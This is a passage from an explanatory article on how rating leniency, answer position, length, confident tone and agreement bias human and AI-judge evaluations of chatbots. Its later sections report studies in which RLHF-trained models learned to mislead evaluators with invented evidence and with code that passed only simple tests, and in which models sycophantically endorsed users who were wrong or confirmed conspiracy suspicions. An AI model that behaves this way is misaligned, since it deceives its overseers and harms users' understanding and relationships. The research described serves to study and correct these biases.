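This ratio is (0.56 + 0.56)/0.4² = 7 for the deserved ratings and (0.24 + 0.16)/0.2² = 10 for the lenient ones, or about 43% more. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 79 ratings per assistant instead of 55. If everyone added two stars, both assistants would average exactly five, and the developer couldn't tell them apart with any number of ratings.

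The order can reverse when raters are more lenient towards one assistant. Suppose A is warm and chatty and its users add a star, while B is dry and gets the ratings it deserves. If all of A's users add the star, A's average rises from 3.8 to 4.6 and passes B's 4.2, even though B is the better assistant. A overtakes B once more than half of A's users add the star.

A model's reputation can also lead people to rate it more or less leniently than other models. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each use one of six models to write image prompts, a job-application message and funny acronyms. Participants first saw a landing page that either described the model accurately, presented it as a stronger model, or presented it as a weaker one. Before using the model, people who had read an inflated description rated its intelligence at 5.46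 out of seven, and those who had read a deflated one rated it at 4.79. After the three tasks, the gap had narrowed from both sides but not closed.

The descriptions had no detectable effect on the quality of the work, which depended on the real model. How much people changed their minds about a model was related to whether it had met their expectations, but not measurably to how good their results were. However, GPT-5 assigned the quality scores, and its correlation with human raters was only 0.30, about the same as between the humans themselves. Noise like that can hide a modest link. The remaining gap is stronger evidence, because it is between people who were randomly assigned different descriptions.

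### Reducing leniency

A developer can start by looking at the whole distribution of ratings, since very different experiences can produce the same average. An average of 4.6 could come from 60% fives and 40% fours, or from 90% fives and 10% ones, in which case one user in ten had a terrible time. A cluster of fives also suggests a ceiling effect, but it doesn't show whether the raters were lenient or delighted.

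Describing each point on the scale in words can spread the ratings out again. "Good" may already be the top rating on an ordinary scale, but if the top is reserved for "the best I have used", raters can give good work a lower rating. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) reports a randomised trial of such positively skewed phrases on a large online labour market. The phrases reduced inflation and made the ratings substantially more informative about who did good work. They could also help with chatbots, whose ratings are also concentrated at the top, but the trial only covered freelancers.

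Private ratings helped Filippas and colleagues identify dissatisfied employers, as long as the ratings had no consequences for freelancers. Once the scores affected freelancers' prospects, hiding the rater's name wasn't enough to keep ratings candid. This is a problem for marketplaces, because they collect ratings so that buyers can act on them. A chatbot developer can more easily keep the scores internal and tell users so.

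Another approach is to remove the penalty for a low score. In 2023 Uber stopped counting ratings that came with complaints about things outside the driver's control, such as price, traffic or a bad map. This protects drivers, but Uber's slides don't show whether passengers became more candid. For a chatbot, the penalty is mainly extra work for the user. The developer can make the comment box optional, or show it after every rating, so that a low rating takes no more work than five stars.

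Side-by-side comparisons remove leniency that applies equally to everything, because a generous rater can't let both answers win. Suppose users compare A and B from the table, and the ratings the two deserve are independent. B is better in 48% of pairs, A in 20%, and they tie in 32%. If the same users gave lenient star ratings instead, 56% of pairs would look tied. Comparisons don't remove a bias toward the warmer assistant, which can still win more often because of it. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the models' names or measuring people's expectations alongside their ratings. Hiding the names works only if users can't recognise a model from its style.

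A rater-severity model tries to estimate how strict each person is. In its simplest form,

rating = quality of the assistant + generosity of the rater + noise

Suppose Ana and Ben both rate assistant C, and Ana gives it four stars while Ben gives it two. Ana appears to be two stars more generous. If Ana also gives assistant A four stars and Ben gives assistant B three, A's four stars are equivalent to two on Ben's scale, so B is ahead. With many raters, a statistical fit makes the same adjustment for everyone at once. Filippas and colleagues allow for such differences between employers in their analysis, to check them as a possible source of error.

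The method requires people who rate several assistants, and enough ratings from each to tell a strict rater from one who happened to get bad responses, which is a problem when few users rate anything. Someone who always gives five stars provides no information about which assistant is better. The model also can't separate generosity that everyone shares from quality, because adding half a star to every rater's generosity fits the data as well as adding half a star to every assistant's quality. And if everyone adds a star only for the warm assistant, the model counts that star as quality.

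## How does an answer's position change which one users choose?

Much of what researchers know about position bias, the effect of an option's place on whether people choose it, comes from studies of web search. When users don't click a search result or a recommended song, they may not have wanted it, or they may not have seen it.

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked students' eye movements as they used Google to answer ten questions, such as where to find the tallest mountain in New York. The students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. The first result may have been better, so the researchers ran a second round in which they secretly varied the order. Some students saw the normal order, some saw the top two results swapped, and some saw all the results in reverse.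 None of them suspected anything. Separate judges then compared the results' summaries for relevance.

Adding up the normal and swapped pages gives these counts for the top two results:

| | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second | Clicked both | Clicked neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First more relevant (64 pages) | 34 | 2 | 2 | 26 |
| Second more relevant (56 pages) | 15 | 9 | 4 | 28 |

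When the second result was better, students who clicked only one of the two still chose the first result in 15 of 24 cases. The researchers call this trust bias because the students seem to have trusted Google to put the best result on top.

Quality still affected which results students clicked. On the reversed pages, the average position of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03. It would have moved to about 8.3 if students had clicked the same results regardless of their position on a page of ten. Only 16 students in the second round had usable eye recordings, so these figures show that both quality and position influenced clicks but don't measure either effect precisely.

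### Two models of clicking

The examination model splits a click into seeing and wanting, as Saito and colleagues did for songs:

P(click) = P(position is looked at) × P(result is relevant)

Suppose 60% of searchers would find a page relevant. If 90% of searchers look at the first position, 54% will click the page when it is there. If 30% look at the fifth position, 18% will click it there. Inverse propensity weighting recovers the 60% in both cases by dividing the click rate by the propensity, which here is the chance that a searcher looks at that position.

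In this model, the chance of looking depends only on the position. The cascade model instead assumes that users read from the top, click the first relevant result and stop. Whether they reach the third result then depends on the two above it:

P(click on third) = (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × *r*₃

Here *r* is each result's chance of being relevant. If all three have a 50% chance, their click rates are 50%, 25% and 12.5%. If the first result's chance rises to 80%, the second's click rate drops to 10% and the third's to 5%, although neither of those results has changed. In the examination model, their click rates would stay the same.

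The eye-tracking data don't quite fit either model. Students who clicked the first result had already looked at the second 57% of the time, which the cascade model rules out. And if people look at the top two results equally often, the simple examination model can't explain why the first gets so many more clicks. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, suggest a model in which the chance of clicking a result after seeing it also depends on its position.

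The cascade model suggests a simple way to learn from clicks. If someone skips the second result and clicks the third, the third is probably better. In the first round of the eye-tracking study, preferences inferred this way matched the judges' 81% of the time, while two judges agreed 90% of the time. But every such preference contradicts the current order, so a system trained only on these preferences tends to reverse the ranking.

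### Measuring the effect with swaps

A developer can measure how much position matters by randomly moving the same result between positions. Suppose a result gets clicks in 30% of searches when it is at the top and in 12% when it trades places with the fourth result. Its relevance hasn't changed, so under the examination model, people look at the fourth position 0.4 times as often as the first. The developer needs only this ratio to weight clicks by position, because multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change which ranking comes out best. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) explains that the swaps can happen with any fixed probability, as long as the developer compares click rates rather than raw counts.

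Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel tried this on a live search engine for scientific articles. For a week, they moved the top result to a random place among the first 21 to estimate how a result's position affects the chance that users look at it. The estimated chance fell to about 12% of its value at the top, so they counted a click that far down about eight times as much. They trained one ranking system on three weeks of ordinary clicks with these weights, and another on the same clicks without them. Users then saw lists that mixed results from both systems. The weighted system won 95 searches, lost 60 and tied 102.

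In simulations, the uncorrected system barely improved with more clicks, because its error came from bias, not noise. The correction still worked when the estimates of how often people look at each position were somewhat wrong. Overestimating this for low positions did little damage, but underestimating it could do harm by giving a few clicks enormous weight.

Another option is to give the model each result's position as an input. During training, the model learns how strongly being first is associated with being chosen. When the model makes predictions, the developer sets the position to the same value for every candidate, so the scores differ only because of the content.

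The Bradley-Terry model can include position in the same way. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, adds a term δ for the order in which people see two versions. Leaving aside ties, the formula becomes

P(A beats B when A comes first) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*a* − *b* + δ)))

If the first answer wins 60% of the time when both are equally good, δ is about 0.4. The developer estimates δ along with the scores but leaves it out when ranking. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a public ranking that includes a similar constant for the side of the screen where an answer appears. It also includes a constant for the model the user was already talking to, since that model's answer may have an advantage.

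Both approaches need the positions to vary. If a product always puts its top-ranked answer first, the data can't be used to tell whether users choose that answer for its quality or its position, and training on those choices may reinforce the ranking.

### Does the first or the last AI answer gain?

Before chatbots, people chose between written answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Until August 2009, the sites listed answers with equal scores oldest first, and after that in random order. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) used the change as a natural experiment. An older answer was up to 30% more likely to be chosen when it came first than when the order was random. The effect of being first grew with the number of answers, which suggests it might be weak when there are only two.

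Position made little or no difference in one large set of votes on AI answers, assuming that the label A marks the same side of the screen throughout the released data. The votes come from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government that shows two anonymous answers side by side. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) found that the model labelled A won 49.94% of the roughly 137,000 votes that named a winner. With that many votes, even a half-point advantage would have been detectable.

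In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), paid annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, with no overall preference in the rest. Most of the gap came from answers they judged only slightly better. This could be recency bias, an advantage for whatever people saw last, but the researchers also suspect that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. The annotators' separate helpfulness ratings favoured the second answer by a similar margin, but these ratings don't show which explanation is right, because annotators gave them with the answers in the same order.

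The effect was far larger in a code editor. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed programmers two suggested completions, one above the other. Pressing Tab accepted the top one and Shift+Tab the bottom one. Although the order was random, users who accepted a suggestion took the top one 86% of the time.

Users spent a median of six seconds before accepting the top completion, which is too long for them to have pressed the easier key by reflex. They spent nine seconds before accepting the bottom one, and longer still when the two completions were similar. Similarity made no such difference when they accepted the top one. Plausibly, many users read the top completion, found it good enough and never compared it closely with the other, much as the cascade model describes. Users may also trust the tool's ordering. In interviews and observations for *Grounded Copilot* (2022), programmers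 who saw several suggestions in a panel believed that the tool had ranked them, with the closest to what they wanted at the top.

Votes on AI answers don't consistently favour the first or the last. Users' goals may explain some of the difference between arenas and code editors. People go to an arena to compare answers, while a programmer in an editor wants to continue coding.

The effect of position is harder to study in regenerated drafts, because the second draft exists only if the user asked for it. If a model's drafts vary in quality and people press "regenerate" mostly after a bad one, the next draft will usually be better, and users will prefer it in most comparisons even without recency bias. The developer can't swap the order to check for that bias, but can choose at random which model writes the second draft, and so compare models fairly in that position.

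The examination model also applies to partly hidden drafts. If a product shows one draft and keeps another behind a menu that 20% of users open, the hidden draft can get at most 20% of choices. If half of the users who open the menu prefer it, it gets 10%, and a developer who doesn't account for the menu will think it is much worse than the visible draft. Published measurements for either design are hard to find.

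### What random order fixes, and what it doesn't

Suppose 70% of users who compare two answers prefer A, but 20% of all users always pick the left one. If A is always on the left, it gets all the votes of the habitual left-pickers and 70% of the rest:

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 76%

If the product chooses the sides at random, A gets only half of the habitual votes:

0.10 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 66%

The table also gives the gap between the answers' scores that a reward model would learn from each set of votes.

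| | Votes for A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone compares | 70% | 0.85 |
| A always on the left | 76% | 1.15 |
| A always on the right | 56% | 0.24 |
| Random sides | 66% | 0.66 |

Randomising the order of the answers removes the advantage of position, since A and B get the favoured position equally often, but votes cast out of habit for that position still pull the result towards 50%. If A is better, it will still rank above B, but by less than it should.

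To undo the pull, let *b* be the share of users who always pick the left and *p* the true preference for A. With random sides,

observed = (1 − *b*) × *p* + *b*/2

and therefore

*p* = (observed − *b*/2)/(1 − *b*)

In the example, (0.66 − 0.10)/0.80 gives 70% again. The developer can estimate *b* from the left side's overall share of the votes. When sides are assigned at random, that share is (1 + *b*)/2, so a share of 60% means that *b* is 20%.

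For the code editor, where users chose the top completion 86% of the time, the same formula gives *b* = 72%. If users preferred one model over another 70% of the time, that model would then win only 55.6% of votes, and the developer would need about 13 times as many votes to distinguish the result from an even split. Randomizing the order kept the ranking fair, but each vote was much less informative. The true value of *b* is uncertain, because users may default to the top completion only when the two seem close.

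*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) takes a more drastic approach to the same data, keeping only the cases where the user accepted the second completion. This works well in the simple model, where 140 of 1,000 votes go to the second completion, all from people who compared the two, and A wins 70% of those votes without any correction. It may work less well with real users, who might look at the second completion mainly when the first is bad.

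Position can affect votes even when each side wins half of them. If 10% of users always pick the left and another 10% always pick the right, the sides still tie, but A's 70% shrinks to 66%. The even result on Compar:IA therefore rules out a general preference for one side, but not opposite habits that cancel out. To detect such habits, a developer would have to check whether some users who vote many times nearly always choose the same side.

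### AI judges have order effects too

Developers often replace users with an AI judge, a language model that reads two answers and picks the better one. One answer comes first in the judge's prompt, and reversing the order often changes the verdict. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When they had to name a winner, the verdict flipped in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b, the most consistent of the four, and in 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts in 25% of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76% for the much older Llama3-8B.

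Some judges are less sensitive to order. The model tested in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) changed its verdict in just under 9% of pairs when the order was swapped, in each of two political science studies. Repeating identical requests produced a different winner only 1.4% of the time, so random variation doesn't explain most of those changes. The model favoured the second statement in one study and showed almost no preference for either position in the other, although the flip rate was the same. As with human voters, a model can choose each position about equally often and still be quite sensitive to order.

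The direction of position bias can also reverse for a single model. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). But *BayesJudge* (2026) had it compare summaries and found 329 cases in which its verdict depended on their order. In 83% of those cases, it chose whichever summary came second. Claude-Haiku-4.5 leaned the same way more strongly, choosing the second in 794 such cases and the first in one. Developers therefore have to measure a judge's bias on the task at hand rather than correct for it using a published figure.

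Some newer models are still sensitive to order. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asked four models which of two attributes a future update should improve. Order hardly affected the choices of GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemma4-31B, but Claude-Sonnet-5 and Qwen3.8-27B changed their choice in nearly half of the decisive pairs when the order was swapped. These rates may differ when the models judge answers rather than choose between attributes.

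The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders, which takes twice as many judgments. This favours neither answer and shows which verdicts depend on the order. But it pulls results towards 50%, as assigning sides at random also does. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), which tested whether language models prefer text by other language models, gives an extreme example. If a judge picks the first item 80% of the time regardless of content, and prefers AI-written text in 90% of the remaining cases, the measured preference is only 58%. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed data from that study and found that order decided a median of 40% of items across 27 runs. At that rate, a true preference of 70% would be measured as 62%.

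Many developers count a pair of answers as a tie if the judge prefers a different one when their order is swapped. Such a tie may only reflect the judge's habit of favouring one position, so it doesn't show that the answers are equally good. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), a Qwen model produced 929 such ties, and in 905 of them it had picked the first-shown answer every time. When the researchers added a false hint in favour of the second answer, ties from always picking the first became rarer and ties from always picking the second became more common.

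The developer can instead discard the pairs where the verdict flips. In the simple example, this restores the 70%, because the discarded verdicts contained no information about quality. But if order matters most when two answers are close, the remaining pairs are the ones that are easier to judge, and the winner's lead will look larger than it is.

A judge can also be consistent without agreeing with users. *DIAL* (2026) treats order effects and disagreement with users as separate problems. It first estimates the judges' order effects, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to learn how the judges' corrected preferences relate to people's. Reversing the order of the answers can't replace the second step, because a judge that favours longer answers will favour them in either position.

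## Which features win approval without making an answer better?

Preference bias may lead people to choose an answer because it is longer, sounds more confident or agrees with them, even if it is no better. To show this, researchers need to measure quality by something other than approval, such as facts they can check.

### Length, lists and emojis

In August 2024 GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, shared sixth place on Chatbot Arena with several much larger ones. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group that then ran the Arena checked whether writing style was part of the reason. They added style to the Bradley-Terry model, much as one can add position:

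P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*a* − *b* + γ*z*)))

Here *z* measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and γ is the effect of length on votes. Suppose the two models are equally good, but A's extra length adds 0.3 on this scale. A then wins 1/(1 + exp(−0.3)), or 57%, of the votes. The ordinary statistical model has no term for length, so it would put A 0.3 points ahead.

As with position, the extended model can separate length from quality only if the difference in length varies between votes. Suppose A's answer is longer in 1,000 votes, of which A wins 574, and the two answers are equally long in another 1,000, of which A wins 500. The ordinary model pools these into 1,074 wins out of 2,000 and gives A a lead of 0.15. The extended model attributes the extra wins to length and gives A and its opponent the same score.

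LMSYS measured the difference in length between two answers as (A − B)/(A + B), so an extra 20 words count for much more beside a 20-word answer than beside a 500-word one. It measured differences in headings, lists and bold text the same way, then rescaled all four features so that their effects could be compared. Length had by far the largest effect, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. At that size, a model whose answers were one unit longer on the rescaled measure would win 56% of the time against an equally good model. When LMSYS left length out of the analysis, the effect of lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers contain more lists.

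The correction changed some models' ranks a lot. The table shows their ranks before and after, for all votes and for votes on hard prompts.

| Model | All votes | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Many models shared a rank, so a jump of several places can reflect a modest change in score. The top model in the overall ranking stayed first.

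LMArena later extended the method in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which adds the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, because newer models had begun to write more emotionally. The site still maintains a style-controlled ranking. A staff member added Gemini Flash 3.5 to the public data after a user, andreferretti, pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that it was missing. Scale AI also corrects its public ranking for style.

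### Does style control remove real merit?

A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, and a longer answer may explain more, so it is hard to separate the appeal of formatting and length from the quality of the answer. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better.

Suppose that, of the 0.3 points that length adds, 0.2 come from useful explanation and 0.1 from looking thorough. A fair ranking would put the wordier model 0.2 points ahead, which means a 55% win rate. Style control removes all 0.3 and ranks the models as tied, which puts the wordier one 0.2 points too low. Without the correction, it would be only 0.1 points too high, so the correction makes the ranking less accurate. If the proportions were reversed, the correction would reduce the error. We can't tell from the votes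 which case applies, because both produce the same 57% win rate.

Arena says the same of its sentiment correction, since cheerful answers may also tend to be better. A randomised trial could help. Researchers would rewrite one answer at different lengths or with different formatting, keeping its content the same, and randomly assign voters to the versions. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such trials.

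Some older studies compare length with a separate measure of quality. In a 2023 experiment, a model's answers became longer and worse when it was trained on a reward learned from Stack Exchange upvotes. In another study from that year, people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The researchers attributed this preference to ChatGPT's chatty, wordy style. People still preferred the human answers more often, and the two percentages alone don't show how many of the preferred ChatGPT answers were wrong.

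### A confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an assured tone hides mistakes. They had language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, with a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and unsure. Crowdworkers, who were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked the errors. The researchers checked a sample of answers themselves to estimate the true error rate.

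| Tone | Crowdworkers found a factual error in | Researchers found one in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the answers that contained the most errors. The researchers' sample had only about 300 answers across five writing styles, so the differences within their column could be due to chance, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may explain their lower true error rate.

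A different group rated the overall quality of the answers, and more assertive answers tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68). This could mean that people reward confidence, or that good answers sound confident. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues found that refusing to answer lowered the overall score much more than a factual error did. Readers notice a refusal at once but have to work to find a false claim.

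Crowdworkers' general impression of an answer also affected how they judged its facts. As a check, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer that a model had written for a different request. Crowdworkers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant. They also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. A good impression may similarly lead raters to accept false statements.

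Training on approval can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and earned $3 if right and $1.50 if wrong. They judged the model before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which version they were seeing.

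In one version of the experiment, the reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes. After training, the evaluators agreed with the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers the evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. In another version, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments, this share rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, above the 50% expected from random guessing.

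The trained models selected misleading evidence or invented it, and made consistent but false arguments. Wen and colleagues saw a similar effect in programming. Their evaluators typically tried two or three simple tests on each program, so the researchers rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests. Evaluators then approved its programs 14.3 percentage points more often, again with little gain in correctness. The model had learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones.

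These were small models from 2023, and a current model would get more of the questions right. The three-minute limit also made mistakes more likely, although someone clicking a thumbs-up in a chat may spend even less time checking. The payments make the result more convincing, because they gave the evaluators a reason to find the truth rather than simply report which answer they liked.

### When is agreement sycophancy?

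Agreement is harder to classify than confidence because the user is often right. A chatbot that confirms a correct sum, for example, is being helpful. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined whether raters favored agreement in HH-RLHF, a dataset published by Anthropic in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. The researchers described each pair by 23 features and estimated how well each feature predicted the choice with the others held constant. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. The result did not show whether people reward agreement when the user is wrong.

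Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) addressed that question in *From Preference Data to Personalization* by first sorting users' claims by whether they were valid. An AI judge then scored each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In tests, the judge agreed with most human labellers 92% of the time on whether an answer agreed inappropriately. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

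| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual, valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Community Alignment is a collection of choices by annotators in five countries, designed to capture diverse values. Its annotators slightly preferred answers that challenged an invalid moral claim. Arena voters strongly preferred answers that agreed with the claim, and this preference grew from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones. In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement shrank as the stakes rose, from 12.5 points to 2.9.

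Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference for agreeable answers weak, and say it undermines the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter. The measured preference is small partly because many pairs of answers were equally agreeable. Excluding those ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and the Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. A 59% win rate is no smaller an effect than the one LMSYS found for a unit of length, although these figures don't control for length or accuracy.

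Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model trained on many examples where agreeing with a valid claim is preferred may learn to associate agreement in general with reward, and then agree with invalid claims too.

The differences between the collections suggest that the way researchers ask for ratings affects the results. Arena voters usually judge replies to their own messages. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers imagined that they had written the request, and the Community Alignment annotators may have paid more attention to values. However, the collections also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers, so the raters' roles may not fully explain the differences.

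### Advice after a quarrel

Personal advice is a harder test, because people may want both comfort and an honest opinion. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models took the user's side. They used requests for advice, statements describing harmful actions, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts on average, and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions. The models dated from 2025 or earlier and included GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the rates may have changed.

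The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the writer of one of four such posts and read a reply that either approved of what they had done or sided with the forum. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an approving or a disapproving version.

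| | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the reply | +9% to +15% | +9% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +43% to +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −21% to −28% | −10% |

People who read approving replies gave them higher ratings and were less willing to repair the relationship than people who read disapproving ones. In letters to the other person in the conflict, about 50% of the first group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the second. In the live chats and one of the other experiments, participants who received approval were also 13% more inclined to use the same model again.

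Many participants didn't see the replies as flattery. They often called the approving model "objective", "fair" or "honest". *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites other research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. If users mistake approval for an impartial opinion, their high ratings may partly reflect that mistake.

The comparison overstates the case in one respect, because neither model gave balanced advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, report that they instructed one model in the live chats to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The higher ratings therefore show that people prefer approval to condemnation, but they might have rated balanced advice just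 as highly. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

The live chats also lack an independent judgement of who was right. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been correct to feel vindicated. The imagined conflicts are better evidence that people can prefer a worse reply, because participants favoured the reply that contradicted the forum's judgement. That judgement reflects the norms of one online community, although the researchers got similar results for the models' behaviour when they used paid crowdworkers as the standard.

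### Conversations that users rated and sometimes regretted

*Who's in Charge?* examines disempowerment potential in everyday conversations with Claude. A conversation has this potential if it could leave someone with a false picture of reality, or if the user hands over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. Another Claude model classified the conversations, and its ratings were within one step of human ratings on a four-step scale more than 95% of the time.

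In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, only about one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. Claude could distort someone's view of reality most often through sycophantic validation, such as telling a user that they really were the target of a conspiracy. The next most common way was false precision, in which Claude gave exact answers to questions that nobody could answer. Confidence and flattery can occur together, as when Claude replied "CONFIRMED" or "100% certain" to a user's suspicions.

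The researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down over about a year. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of disempowerment and across subject areas.

When conversations contained signs of actual harm, ratings depended on the kind of harm. The share of thumbs-up was still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice or accepted its moral judgement against their own values. In the latter cases, users often expressed regret. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, then returned to say "it wasn't me". Most people who had come to believe a conspiracy theory continued to believe it, so they had no reason to rate the conversation poorly.

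The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Users with a personal crisis may also be more grateful for any help than users with a broken spreadsheet, although the similar results within subject areas make this less likely to explain the whole difference.

The researchers also tested whether a reward model shared the preference for disempowering answers seen in users' thumbs ratings. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then picked the best from sets of increasing size. The share of disempowering answers among its picks stayed about the same as the sets grew, so the reward model neither favoured nor discouraged them.

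### Who may call a preference a bias?

Calling a preference a bias implies that it departs from some better standard. If users like warm answers, a developer who discounts their votes may just be replacing their taste with its own. People often defer to doctors and accountants, and *Who's in Charge?* allows that they may simply want to defer to an AI too. The paper doesn't treat deference as harmful in itself.

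The disagreement arises partly because people use one word for several measurements. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they were right to shout at their sister, and the chatbot says yes.

| Standard | How to measure it | What might happen |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate liking | A thumbs-up straight after the reply | The user feels relieved and clicks it |
| Judgement on reflection | A second rating, after the user has considered the sister's side | The user decides that the reply was one-sided |
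| Later outcomes | A follow-up weeks later, or a check of the facts | The sisters still aren't speaking |

On factual questions, a rating can be wrong by the user's own standard, so nobody needs to impose a different one. The evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues wanted to find the correct answer and earned more if they did, so they failed by their own standard when a convincing argument led them to the wrong one. Someone who gives five stars to a confident answer about a drug dose and later learns that it was wrong has made the same kind of mistake.

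Reflection can change ratings even without new facts. Hosking and colleagues compared people who rated overall quality directly with people who first checked for a list of possible errors. For almost every type of error, the second group's overall ratings were more closely related to the errors they had found. So a quick rating doesn't reliably show how the same person would rate the answer after looking harder. But giving people a checklist also meant telling them what to care about, and a user who values charm over accuracy could fairly object to that.

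Reflection doesn't help users recognize a bad answer if the answer has changed the beliefs they use to judge it. The Claude users who adopted conspiracy theories would probably still have approved of those conversations a week later. Outcomes can reveal such errors, but they take time to appear and have many causes. The sisters, for example, might have stopped speaking whatever the chatbot had said. Someone also has to decide which outcomes are good, since ending a relationship can harm one person and help another.

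The user's rating does not reflect the sister's interests. The user could prefer the flattering reply at once, on reflection and years later, even if it was unfair to the sister. The rating may then accurately record what the user wants, and the objection to training on it is moral rather than statistical.

Warmth may be easier to defend than approval. In one of their experiments on imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone separately from the verdict, so that some replies were friendly but disapproving. The friendly tone had no detectable effect on whether participants thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends. A chatbot could therefore be kind to someone without endorsing what they did. But warmth and approval may be harder to separate in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warm made them less accurate and more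 sycophantic.

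## How does a small bias grow when a system learns from its own feedback?

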